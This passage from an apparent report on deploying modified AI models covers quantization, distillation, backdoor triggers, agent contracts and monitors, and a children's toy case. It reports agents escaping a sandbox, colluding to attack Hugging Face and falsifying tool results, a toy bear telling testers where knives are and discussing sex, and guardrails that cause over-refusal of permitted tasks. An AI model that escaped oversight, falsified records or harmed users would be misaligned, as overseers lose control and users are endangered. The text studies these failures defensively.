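Light compression did little harm, but knowing that a model was compressed to 4 bits is not enough to predict the result. Kaya (2026) investigated why in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* On 400 prompts designed to get around refusals, a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied 34.8% of the time, down from 45.0% for the original. It also refused more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious in general. A 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B became less safe on a different test, which started the reply with compliant words. Qwen3-4B did not change significantly on either test.

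Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors among the weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. The resulting changes in behaviour averaged close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and larger errors in the same pattern produced larger shifts. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding. This pattern differs between compression programs, so an integrator has to test the exact file it will use.

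Such a test has to separate a real shift from random changes. Kaya's 8-bit copies showed no significant shift in their rates, but the verdict on individual answers changed for 3% to 10% of prompts. What matters is the balance. Of the 400 answers from the 4-bit Llama, 54 changed from complying to refusing and 13 changed the other way, which gives a net fall of (54 − 13)/400, or about 10 points. If a fraction c of n answers change, about equally in both directions, the 95% margin of error is roughly

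1.96 √(c/n)

With c at 10%, 400 prompts give a margin of about 3 points, and a margin of 1 point takes about 3,800 prompts.

Compression can affect bias as well as refusals. *Quantization Undoes Alignment* (2026) reports that after 3-bit compression, models showed bias on 6% to 21% of the test items on which they had been unbiased, and that standard quality measures did not detect the change. Neither Kaya nor Kadadekar tested large models, which may tolerate rounding better or worse.

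### What a student learns from its teacher

The evidence is mixed on whether a distilled model inherits the safety of either its teacher or the model it was before training. According to *Imprinting* (2026), students trained on ordinary tasks can pick up the teacher's disposition toward harm along with its skill, and a harm-avoiding teacher can make its student more cautious than before, though the transfer was weaker for some pairs of models. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless tasks can instead weaken the student's existing refusals.

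Distillation can also improve a student model in one respect while making it worse in another. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher leaked private information less often than ordinary instruction-trained models (49.7% against 96.5% in one type of attack). But they refused 32% of harmless prompts about moral questions, while the instruction-trained models refused 0.5%. Developers can aim to transfer only some of a teacher's behavior. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly every harmless instruction, but its student learned to refuse harmful requests without copying this behavior.

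*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) found that a student agent could acquire its teacher's destructive behaviors. The student tended towards destructive actions when instructions were ambiguous, but it largely obeyed explicit prohibitions. An integrator using such a student would do better to explicitly forbid the deletion of patient records than to rely on the model to avoid deleting them.

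Inspecting the text used to fine-tune a model may not reveal what the model will learn. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described an example they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the procedure. Experimenters tell a teacher model that it loves cats, then have it continue sequences of random numbers. They keep only the properly formatted numbers and fine-tune a student model on them. In some cases, the student then names "cat" as its favourite animal far more often than before.

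Nief and colleagues found this channel fragile in open models. It disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA, and it depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. In one test, 8.9% of the original model's answers mentioned wolves. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, the figure was 50.4% with the system prompt used in training and 12.9% with none. This fragility gives integrators limited reassurance, because LoRA is popular and companies often deploy a model with the same system prompt they used in training.

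### The provider's service and the downloaded file

Some providers fine-tune a model for the customer and host the result, so they have the customer's data, the original model and the modified one. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) uses all three to look for harmful modifications before deployment.

Checking only the training data is not enough. Qi and colleagues ran 100 plainly harmful training answers through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged 21. GPT-4 flagged all 100, but none of the filters they tested caught a subtler set, and training on that set also removed most of the model's refusals. A collection like Alpaca contains nothing for a filter to catch. In October 2026, Anthropic researchers showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Screening also requires the provider to inspect the customer's data,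 which a customer such as a hospital may not be allowed to share.

Testing the finished model avoids some of these problems, but it can miss harmful behavior set off by a hidden trigger. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave the worst-rated responses to 4.2% of harmful instructions in an ordinary audit, and to 63.3% when the prompt contained the trigger. An honest integrator has no reason to build such a model, but might download one from somebody else.

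Once a provider has released the weights, it sees none of this. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) assumes that whoever downloads a model controls all further training, and argues that built-in defences erode as that training continues. Defences against accidental damage are uncertain too: *TamperBench* (2026) found no benefit from one that its designers meant for harmless fine-tuning. (A provider can keep more control by withholding the weights, and European law treats some modifiers as providers themselves.)

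The provider of a downloadable model can still state one easily checked assumption, that the weights are the ones it tested. It can publish a checksum, a short code computed from the file, which any integrator can recompute and compare. A LoRA correction may sit in a separate file and leave the original's checksum unchanged, so the assumption has to cover everything the software loads. If the checksums match, the provider's results are about the model in use. A third party's 4-bit copy will always produce a mismatch, which shows only that something has changed.

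### What survives and how to retest it

Safeguards outside the model survive any change to its weights if they keep running and don't depend on how the model behaves. The dose calculator will still reject a body weight of 170 kg. A provider's filters also survive, but only on a model the provider hosts.

A claim that the model lacks some ability probably survives quantization, which involves no new training. It may not survive fine-tuning or distillation, because people use both to add abilities. Claims about the model's dispositions, such as refusal or lack of bias, are the least secure, although light compression has so far changed these dispositions little. A retest of these claims has to compare the modified model with its predecessors on the same prompts.

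| Modification | Models to compare | What to add to the provider's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | The original, and if possible a copy trained on the same prompts with known good answers | Separate results for each behaviour, and general questions in the format of the training data |
| Quantization | The uncompressed model, with an 8-bit copy to gauge random changes | Harmful and harmless requests, in numbers large enough for the required margin |
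| Distillation | The teacher and the student before training | Ambiguous tasks, and the system prompts used in training and deployment |

If the modified model fails, the integrator can go back to an earlier copy from the same training run, try another compression format or clean the data, and then test again. The hospital's model has been both fine-tuned and compressed. The integrator needs to test the final file, because a pass before compression gives no evidence about the effects of the rounding that followed.

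This kind of retest gives the integrator a new rate. A guarantee that the model is disposed not to cause harm is harder to restore, because the integrator would have to repeat audits like Anthropic's on its modified version or give up the claim.

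## Tools, permissions and autonomy in agent programs

An agent's failures depend on both the model and what the integrator lets it do. Suppose the provider tests the hospital assistant in a setup where it drafts drug orders and a nurse approves each one. The integrator then connects it to the pharmacy's ordering system, removes the approval step for repeat prescriptions and lets it run overnight. The model misreads patients' weights as often as before, but an error that a nurse would have caught now reaches the patient. The integrator chooses the tools, permissions, approval steps and running time, so a provider whose claims rely on them has to list them among its deployment assumptions.

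### The autonomy envelope

Bensalem and colleagues, whose layered bounds for agents came up earlier, write an agent's freedom of action as a triple

(L, Π, H)

in which L is the level of autonomy, Π is the set of permitted actions and tools, and H is the longest the agent may run before a checkpoint. They call this the autonomy envelope. For the hospital assistant, L could be "drafts orders for a nurse to approve", Π could include reading notes and drafting orders but not deleting records, and H could be 10 orders.

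The envelope can change during a task, and Bensalem and colleagues require it to shrink when conditions get worse. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms in a care home and bring water to residents who need it. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the robot's software removes that visit from the plan. A corridor is badly lit, so the robot may use it only at low speed. If the robot leaves the range of conditions for which engineers certified it, every later guarantee is void, even if the robot can physically carry on.

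A checkpoint limits how far a hidden error can spread. If the second hospital's records are in pounds, a pharmacist who reviews the assistant's work after every 10 orders might notice the wrong doses before the eleventh order, while an assistant that runs all night without review could send hundreds of incorrect orders.

A provider also has to decide whether its assumption is "exactly these tools" or "at most these tools". Removing a tool usually preserves claims about what the agent cannot do, since an assistant without a delete function can't use one to delete records. A claim about accuracy may no longer hold, because an assistant that loses access to the weight chart may start guessing. An integrator can therefore remove tools without new tests only if it relies solely on claims about what the agent cannot do.

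*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) adds limits on time, cost and the number of tool calls, along with a condition about evidence. If the assistant looks up a patient's allergies and the database doesn't respond, the program must not treat this as "no allergies". It has to withhold the order or pass it to a person, and name the missing information. Song proposes this as a method for companies and has not tested it in a controlled experiment, but the distinction between a failed lookup and a finding of no allergies is easy to adopt.

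### Asking, checking and removing the capability

An integrator can impose the same condition in several ways, some of which fail more easily than others. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three strengths. The table applies them to an invented rule that the hospital assistant must never order more than 1,000 mg.

| Strength | How the program imposes the limit | What could break it |
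|---|---|---|
| Prompt-only | The instructions ask the model not to exceed 1,000 mg | A model error, or text in a note that tells the model otherwise |
| Code-checked | Ordinary code reads each order and rejects larger doses | A bug in that code |
| Capability-bound | The ordering tool offers a menu of doses, none above 1,000 mg | Nothing the model does |

Only the code check and the missing capability give the provider or the hospital a limit they can rely on without trusting the model. An integrator who sets a limit only in the prompt is in effect assuming that the model will follow it, which the provider may never have guaranteed.

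Weng and colleagues studied how integrators impose such conditions in practice. They examined 496 call sites in 40 popular open-source agent systems, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. A call site is a place where a program sends a request to a model and acts on the reply. The calls produced 917 kinds of output. Of these, 48% could determine what the program did next or ran as code, and 73% of that group took effect without any person seeing them.

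Reading the code shows which checks exist but not which are missing, and an analyst who starts from the code tends to accept its omissions. Weng and colleagues therefore divided the work among four AI agents that could not see each other's working. One read the code and described what each call had to achieve, leaving out how the program currently checked it. A second saw only this description and wrote the expected contract. It could include a constraint only if the constraint prevented a concrete failure and blocked no legitimate behaviour. A third listed the constraints the code imposed, and a fourth compared them with the expected contract. Human reviewers made 17,428 judgements of the agents' work.

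Some knowledge of the code could still have leaked into the expected contracts through the description. But 15% of the expected constraints had no counterpart in the code, so the contracts were not simply copied from it.

### Many checks, few complete contracts

Across the 40 systems, only 5.3% of call sites met their whole contract, and the programs left 63% of the expected constraints unmet. Code checks something both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, so a simple count of checks makes the systems look more careful than they are.

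The two results are compatible because most checks were incomplete. Programs covered only some values or code paths for 39% of the expected constraints, and omitted another 15% entirely. The remaining unmet constraints were too weak, came too late, or conflicted with what the program allowed. Checks on replies were the most common and the least adequate. Nearly all the constraints that programs placed on replies were code checks, but 72% of the constraints that replies needed were unmet. Programs tended to check a reply's format more often than whether the model was allowed to choose the proposed action.

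Integrators rarely removed capabilities, which is the strongest protection. Where the expected contract called for removal, programs removed the capability in 25% of cases, used a code check instead in 40% and relied on a request in the prompt in 8%. They also relied on the prompt to enforce 268 constraints that code could easily have checked. For example, the financial agent TradingAgents asks the model for at most eight indicators from a list of exact names, but its code checks only that the reply contains a tool call.

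A check can also exist and have no effect, so an auditor cannot rely on counting checks. Gemini CLI has an optional safety check that uses a model to judge whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the model's answer is empty or unreadable, or if the request fails, the program allows the action. Five of the six paths through this code approve the action. In Skyvern, a program that operates web browsers, the policy check refused a click in every test run, but the code that performs clicks never read the refusal.

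The 5.3% is a strict measure, though. A typical call needs about four constraints, and if programs met each one independently with probability 0.37, only about 2% of such calls would meet all four. Weng and colleagues ruled out 83% of the 1,697 gaps as security threats, often because the gap arose before the model replied or because a later check stopped the bad value. They also set aside gaps whose only effect was a failed run or a worse answer, though a hospital might not want to ignore these.

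The researchers traced the gaps that mattered most to 60 distinct faults, and 38 of these led to failures when they ran the code. Some failures happened without an attacker. For example, in all five runs, the general-purpose assistant JARVIS chose a tool that wasn't on the list it had been given. Small code changes, of 1 to 366 lines, stopped all 38 original failures. The changes still stopped 35 when the researchers varied the input, and they completely fixed 23 of the faults. Many of the other faults needed a judgement about meaning that simple code can't make, or a stronger sandbox (a closed environment that limits what the agent's code can reach).

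Of the 22 faults that caused no failure, 15 were harmless in the tests only because the model refused to produce the dangerous reply or its host's safety filter prevented it. Those systems' integrators depend on a guarantee that appears nowhere in their code. They could lose this protection without changing their code if they switch models or the provider updates the current one. Weng and colleagues ran these tests with only one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so their results do not give the failure rate with each system's usual model.

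### Separating the agent's faults from the environment's

When an agent does something wrong, the integrator needs to know whether the agent broke its guarantee or something else broke an assumption. The remedies differ, since retraining the model won't repair a faulty database. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a program that reports the two kinds of failure separately.

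ContrAgent monitors the agent's tool calls. Each contract is a pair of formulas in a logic that can express order and counting, such as "no refund before an approval" or "at most two transfers". The assumption may refer only to what the environment controls, including tool results, user input and the caller's permissions. The guarantee may also refer to the agent's own actions. Ordinary code evaluates both formulas at each step, so the same record always produces the same verdict, and no second model is needed to interpret it.

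The paper's example is a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The contract guarantees that the agent issues no refund before an approval and never refunds more than $42. After the approval is given, the agent proposes a refund of $50. ContrAgent evaluates the call before it runs. The refund exceeds the limit, and nothing the agent does later could repair this, so the contract fails and ContrAgent blocks the refund. The contract's assumption is "true", which every environment satisfies, so only the agent can be at fault.

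Xiao and colleagues also describe a policy with a real assumption, which is that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information. The guarantee is that the agent keeps refunds within the authorised limit. The table shows invented cases in which the correct limit is $42 and the monitor can read the service's reply.

| Reply from the policy service | Proposed refund | ContrAgent's finding |
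|---|---|---|
| $42 | $30 | No violation |
| $42 | $50 | The agent broke the guarantee |
| An error message | $50 | The environment broke the assumption |
| $420, because of a typing mistake | $50 | No violation |

Under the bare definition of a contract, the error message releases the agent from its promise. ContrAgent instead intervenes when an assumption is broken and can withhold the bad reply from the agent, which is much closer to what an integrator needs. The last row is a silent violation, like the weights in pounds, because $420 looks like a valid limit. Detecting it requires comparing the service's answer with the company's actual policy.

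### Results in customer service

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven settings, including a bank, a hotel and a university. In some tasks, the organisation's rules permit the request, and success is the share of these tasks that the agent completes. In others, the rules forbid the request, and safety is the share in which the forbidden action does not go through. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and was given 40 tasks in each setting.

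| Protection | Success | Safety | Added time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | – |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| A second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

Prompting and the second model made the agent safer mostly by making it refuse too much. ContrAgent raised safety from 32% to 98% and lowered success by one percentage point. The difference grew with the number of rules. With 10 or more rules, the prompted agent completed 18% of the permitted tasks, while the agent under ContrAgent completed all of them. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, safety fell to 45% when the rules were in the prompt but stayed at 98% with ContrAgent. Success fell from 90% to 68%, because blocking bad actions doesn't make a model more capable.

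These results depend on how completely the contracts cover the rules. Xiao and colleagues also replayed the contracts over 5,435 recorded runs in which various models had done something forbidden, and the contracts caught 75% of them. They caught 55% of the 95 runs by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model in the live test. The researchers attribute the misses to rules that the contracts did not cover. The 98% figure may partly reflect the particular tasks in the live test, so an integrator should not expect it in general. Two of the three researchers also work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent.

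Checking tool calls can expose violations that outcome tests miss. In another customer-service benchmark, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 completed between 25% and 60% of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the setting, but in each of these tasks it broke a rule on at least one attempt. Most violations were of a minor rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Without that rule, the share of tasks it completed on all four attempts with no violations rose from zero to between 19% and 59%. Integrators who use such contracts need to separate the rules that matter for safety from the rest, as Šljivo and colleagues do with strong and weak contracts.

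### What a tool-call check cannot see

A monitor of tool calls misses harm that the agent does in words. For example, the hospital assistant could wrongly tell a nurse that two drugs are safe together without calling any tool. In a test with hostile instructions hidden in documents, 82% of the attacks that got past ContrAgent involved no malicious tool call. In the rest, the agent made a harmful call with values that were legitimate in themselves.

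A tool call can comply with every rule and still be wrong for the patient. An order for 440 mg of a permitted drug for a child on the ward passes checks on the drug, the patient's identity and a 1,000 mg limit, but it is an overdose because the child weighs 20 kg. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that depended on facts in the environment's database because the record of calls did not contain those facts.

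The monitor in ContrAgent also relies on the software around the agent for an accurate record of each call and result, and ContrAgent does not try to protect that record. An agent that could alter the record could therefore break its guarantee without triggering an alarm.

### Proof before action

ContrAgent requires someone to work out in advance which calls are dangerous. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) shifts much of this work to the agent. The parties state what must remain true, and the agent attaches a formal proof to each tool call showing that the call will keep it true. A program called the Airlock checks the proof and refuses the call if the proof is wrong.

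In one example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book a trip for at most €2,000, including fees. Once the agent has committed €900, it can prove that a booking capped at €1,100 stays within the budget, but no valid proof exists for a cap of €1,101. The agent can divide the money as it likes, without anyone setting a separate limit for each hotel. If it prefers a hotel that pays the agency a commission, it still has to prove that the hotel meets the family's minimum rating.

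This gives a stronger guarantee than a monitor with hand-written rules, because it covers every clause in the contract and holds for any agent, including a malicious one. The guarantee still assumes that the formal description of each tool covers everything the tool can do, that the Airlock's records match the world, and that the clauses express what the parties wanted. If a hotel can charge more than the agreed cap, the family may pay too much even though the agent's proof is correct.

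Ciliberto and colleagues also assume isolation, meaning that the agent affects the world only through calls that the Airlock has accepted. If the agent can act in another way, it can violate the proofs' assumptions, and the guarantee no longer follows. They suggest running the agent in a sandbox with no network connection, except to the model's provider where the contract allows it. The proofs can't establish that a particular sandbox is secure, so somebody has to show this by other means.

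### When the agent breaks its own assumption

OpenAI was relying on isolation in July 2026 when its agents broke into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown weaknesses in it. They communicated with each other, reached the internet and entered systems belonging to OpenAI and Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents that used the unauthorised channel, of which 700 joined the attack.

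The breach of the assumption went unrecognised for long enough to matter. The intrusion into Hugging Face peaked between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that on 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected its data. An internal team had noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but staff handling a related security incident in early July did not grasp its significance.

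The incident exposes a problem with the definition of a contract. Let A be "the agent has no access to outside systems" and G be "the agent harms no outside system". An agent that escapes and attacks another company makes A false, and the definition requires G only when A holds, so the agent has kept its contract. The theory assumes that a component cannot control its environment, which is true of the dose calculator but may not be true of an agent that can write and run programs.

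It also weakens the claim that a capability-bound constraint cannot fail. OpenAI had tried to remove one capability, internet access, but the software it used to do so had flaws. Removing a capability is still the strongest option, but its strength depends on how well the agent can attack the barrier.

One remedy is to move part of the assumption into the guarantee by having the provider promise that the agent won't try to get around its restrictions. That promise concerns the model's disposition, which is difficult to test. The other remedy is to assume that the sandbox withstands anything this particular agent might attempt. Whether it does depends on the model's skill, so the integrator would have to retest the sandbox whenever it switched to a more capable model.

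Other parts of the configuration also mattered. OpenAI ran these tests without its production safeguards or its monitors of the agents' reasoning. In an evaluation designed after the incident, running the model with ChatGPT's own scaffold and instructions could reduce its tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Some agents also turned to riskier strategies the more they reasoned about tasks that seemed impossible, so the provider's evidence about a model that works for ten minutes may not apply to one that works for days.

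One agent hesitated because it had no permission to touch outside systems, then continued when another agent gave it the go-ahead. A simple contract condition such as "approval given" would allow this failure, so the condition has to specify who can give approval and how the program verifies it. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture covers only single agents, and suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back to a verified person.

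Greenblatt reports that the agents also deliberately falsified tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts examined. The examples were easily recognisable trials, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in changing the original records. Even so, a monitor such as ContrAgent should take its record from a system that the agent cannot write to.

OpenAI now requires monitoring of the model's reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluations. The company estimates that its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule limits how long a suspect agent can run, much as H does in the autonomy envelope, but only if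 the monitor detects the agent and the people on call can still stop it.

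## A children's toy that broke its model provider's rules

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, reported that a talking teddy bear named Kumma told users where to find knives and discussed sexual practices in detail. The toymaker FoloToy sold the bear for $99 and ran it on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default. OpenAI's rules already required developers to protect minors, but the problem became public only after outsiders tested a bear themselves. OpenAI suspended FoloToy about a day after the report came out.

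### An hour with the bear

*Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross et al., 2025) describes PIRG's tests of three AI toys. PIRG also bought a fourth, but it could not hold an internet connection. The researchers asked each toy they tested about dangerous objects, sex, drugs and violence, both at the start of a conversation and later in conversations lasting 10 minutes to an hour.

When running on GPT-4o, Kumma told the researchers where people keep knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. If they raised a mature topic early in a conversation, it tended to give some information and then change the subject. In longer conversations, this restraint disappeared. In one that had moved from the cartoon Peppa Pig to ideas for a date, a researcher mentioned "kink". Kumma explained the idea, listed several varieties on request and asked which would be the most fun to explore. In other exchanges, it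 described sexual roleplay between teachers and students, and between parents and children, though the researchers had not brought up either.

The testers were adults probing the toy on purpose, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask such questions in the same way. The report therefore shows that the bear could say these things, but not that it ever said them to a child. The most detailed instructions for lighting a match came from a Mistral model rather than an OpenAI one, after the researchers switched models in Kumma's web settings, as any owner could.

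### Two rules about age

OpenAI had stated a condition about users' age in two places, and the two versions are inconsistent. Its terms of use set a minimum age of 13, and it confirmed to PIRG that younger children may not use its services. But its usage policies tell developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to sexual or violent content, which implies that some users are minors.

If the age limit applies to toys, any toy for a three-year-old is in breach when the child uses it, however well it behaves. Curio, another toymaker in the test, markets its talking rocket for ages 3 to 12 and lists OpenAI among the companies that may receive children's data, so it would be in breach too. If only the usage policies apply, OpenAI permits such toys as long as the developer makes them safe. When PIRG asked OpenAI about its position on products for children, OpenAI pointed to the usage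 policies. This suggests that only those policies apply, but the rules should be clear enough that toymakers don't have to guess.

A duty to keep minors safe is also an awkward assumption for a contract, because what a child hears depends partly on the model and not only on its deployment. FoloToy could meet the condition only by predicting how GPT-4o would behave with a child or by filtering its replies. OpenAI promised little that would help FoloToy predict this, and it warns on its ChatGPT help page that the output may not suit all ages.

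OpenAI had disclosed one useful limitation in August 2025, when it said that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation goes on. Kumma introduced itself as "your best AI friend", which invites long conversations. An integrator who took the warning seriously would have tested the bear for an hour, as PIRG did, or kept conversations short. Miko 3, a small robot in the same test, normally kept no memory of earlier prompts. This made it less engaging, but its conversations were also less able to drift gradually into forbidden topics.

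OpenAI could have turned its warning into conditions that a toymaker can check, such as a filter on every reply and an hour-long test before launch with a published list of questions.

### Why nobody noticed

Several parties could have discovered the breach, but each lacked something.

| Party | What it could observe | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| FoloToy | The finished toy, its settings and its likely buyers | A stated age range, an age setting and adequate safeguards in long conversations |
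| Parents | The child's age | Any record of what the child and the bear had said |
| OpenAI | Presumably the text of conversations on its models | The user's age, and a test of the finished toy |

The text alone often can't show whether a conversation breaks the rules, because a question about kink may be allowed if it comes from an adult. Kumma had no setting where a parent could specify the user's age. Parents could type in some background about the child, but in PIRG's tests this had no clear effect on the conversation. FoloToy also failed to ask for parental consent before collecting data, although US law requires this for children under 13. Asking would have given the company a record that the user was a child, which it could have used to select stricter settings. A letter from Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) cited PIRG's findings on missing consent as a concern about AI toys in general.

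OpenAI could have learned about the bear from FoloToy's product page, which stated that GPT-4o powered it. FoloToy's instructions probably told the model to play a teddy bear, and if so, OpenAI received those instructions with every conversation. OpenAI told PIRG that it monitors activity for violations and gives developers tools for detecting harmful content, but PIRG could not establish whether developers have to use the tools. OpenAI has not publicly mentioned an earlier alert about FoloToy. Its monitoring may have missed the bear, or may have flagged it without anyone acting.

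Monitoring conversations one at a time is hard. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, that 100 of them expose a child to sexual content, and that its detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Staff would receive 90 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 alerts would be real. Judging a developer's account as a whole is much easier, since nearly every conversation on a toymaker's account comes from a toy.

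The simplest way to find the toymakers is to ask new developers what they are building. PIRG tried signing up as a developer for a follow-up report in March 2026. NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* reports that Anthropic asked whether PIRG planned to build a product for minors. PIRG still built a simulated teddy bear for children on the platforms of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, each took less than 15 minutes and the companies did little vetting. The demonstrations show that a developer can build a working product before anyone checks the developer's answer about what it is building. The bears never went on sale, so it remains unknown what the providers would have done about a real toy with thousands of users.

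PIRG avoided most of these difficulties by buying the finished product and talking to it, much as engineers could have found the Ariane 5 fault by running the real guidance unit on the new trajectory. A provider could do the same. The March report identified more than 20 toys said to run on OpenAI's models. At Kumma's price, 20 of them would cost about $2,000, and testing each would take somebody a day or two. But developers build many other kinds of product, and a toymaker can change the model or the instructions the day after a test. The toys' answers also varied from one conversation to the next, so an hour of good answers is weak evidence of how a toy will behave later.

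Outside testing also depends on the product being on sale. A consumer group can buy a teddy bear and test it, but it has no access to the hospital assistant, which runs behind a login on a ward. If the assistant's integrator broke one of the provider's conditions, the outsiders best placed to notice would be nurses and patients, who have probably never read the provider's terms.

### What suspension achieved

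The report came out on 13 November. By the next day, PIRG had announced that OpenAI had suspended the developer, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025). In a fuller statement, included in Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, OpenAI cited its ban on using its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". It didn't cite the age limit of 13 or identify the conversations that broke the rule.

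FoloToy stopped selling the bear, spent about a week on an internal audit and then put it back on sale with what it described as better content moderation. Accounts conflict about which model the returned bear uses. AFP found on FoloToy's website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by ByteDance. But Particle.news' *AI Teddy Bear Returns to Sale as Confusion Grows* notes that the news site Futurism had seen GPT-5.1 among the options in Kumma's settings, and that neither FoloToy nor OpenAI had confirmed a reinstatement. OpenAI has not disclosed the terms of the suspension, so the public doesn't know what FoloToy would have had to fix, or who would have checked.

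Suspension can protect a provider's reputation and still leave children at risk, because it cuts off only one model and Kumma's owners could already choose another. If FoloToy did move to Coze, OpenAI lost whatever ability it had to see the bear's conversations. Suspension also doesn't involve recalling toys from people's homes or telling parents why the bear has changed. A toy can at least be shut off safely. A bear that stops talking may upset a child, but a drug pump that stops working could leave a patient without a dose.

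The bear did get better. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that by December 2025, PIRG found it no longer explained how to light matches or talked about kinks. A year after the first test, it cut off inappropriate conversations even when they ran long. The suspension, the bad publicity, the new filters and the change of model, if there was one, may all have helped. They came within a few weeks of each other, so it is impossible to say how much of the improvement was due to OpenAI.

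### Who was responsible

The case against FoloToy is straightforward. It chose to put the model in a teddy bear, and OpenAI's rules apply to every developer who uses its API. FoloToy was the only party in control of the whole product. Curio's toy rocket kept to clear limits in long conversations and refused to talk about weapons even in a game about Norse warriors. Curio doesn't disclose which models it uses, so the comparison isn't exact, but its toy suggests a small company can do considerably better with commercially available models. Unlike some competitors, FoloToy didn't even claim on its website to have strong safeguards.

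PIRG puts more of the blame on the providers. Its lead researcher, R.J. Cross, objects that AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children and then leave it to "unvetted third parties to make it safe". OpenAI sold access without checking what FoloToy was making, and the safeguards that failed during a long conversation were partly its own. OpenAI says, and repeated after the March 2026 report, that it has strict policies, runs classifiers (programs that detect forbidden content) and takes action against developers who break the rules.

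FoloToy seems more to blame for this bear, because talking to its own product for an hour would have revealed the problem. But a provider that relies on every developer to run that test, and doesn't ask to see the result, should expect some of them to skip it. In the car industry, by contrast, an assessor examines both the chip supplier's work and the finished vehicle. American toys also need independent testing for hazards such as lead, small parts and excessive noise, but Murray and colleagues' list of these hazards doesn't include what a toy says.

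### The same failure in other toys

Tests of other toys suggest that Kumma was not an isolated case. Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews children's media, found that 27% of the outputs from the AI toys it tested were inappropriate for children, although every toy had safeguards. Because this figure comes from deliberate testing, it does not measure how often families would encounter such outputs in ordinary play.

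Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that two of the seven toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit answers and explained where to find dangerous objects, and that their safeguards again weakened as conversations went on. One of the two, a plastic bunny from Alilo marketed for children as young as 3, had also failed the year before. After the earlier failure, Alilo had promised a detailed review, and OpenAI was looking into whether the company used its API at all. A provider needs to know whether a toy runs on its model before it can enforce any conditions on it.

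Lawmakers have started to replace conditions on a toy's behaviour with limits on its sale. A senator's January 2026 letter to OpenAI and Mattel (California State Senate, 2026) describes his bill for a four-year moratorium on toys with built-in chatbots. *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026), from the trade site toynews-online.biz, reports that California will pause sales of such toys for under-16s from 1 January 2027, and that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's have withdrawn two of the toys that PIRG tested. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the state has also enacted laws that limit children's chatbot sessions. Where these limits cover toys, they would at least address the weakness that PIRG keeps finding.

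A ban on sales is easier to check than a duty to keep minors safe, because an inspector can read the box instead of testing the toy's conversation at length. But the ban still depends on sellers stating the age honestly. Daily Voice reports that many Amazon listings promoted AI toys for children as young as 3 while giving an age setting of 16 to 18. A provider that asked toymakers to send the user's age with each API request would face the same problem, because they could misstate that age too. In November 2026, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts used a broader test when they asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of AI toys that children under 16 are likely to use, whatever age the seller lists.

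## When the user is an attacker

FoloToy gained nothing when its bear talked about knives, so a clear warning and an hour of testing might have prevented it. Warnings don't help when the user wants to cause harm. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, its programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Anthropic attributed the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group and made it public that November.

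### The espionage campaign

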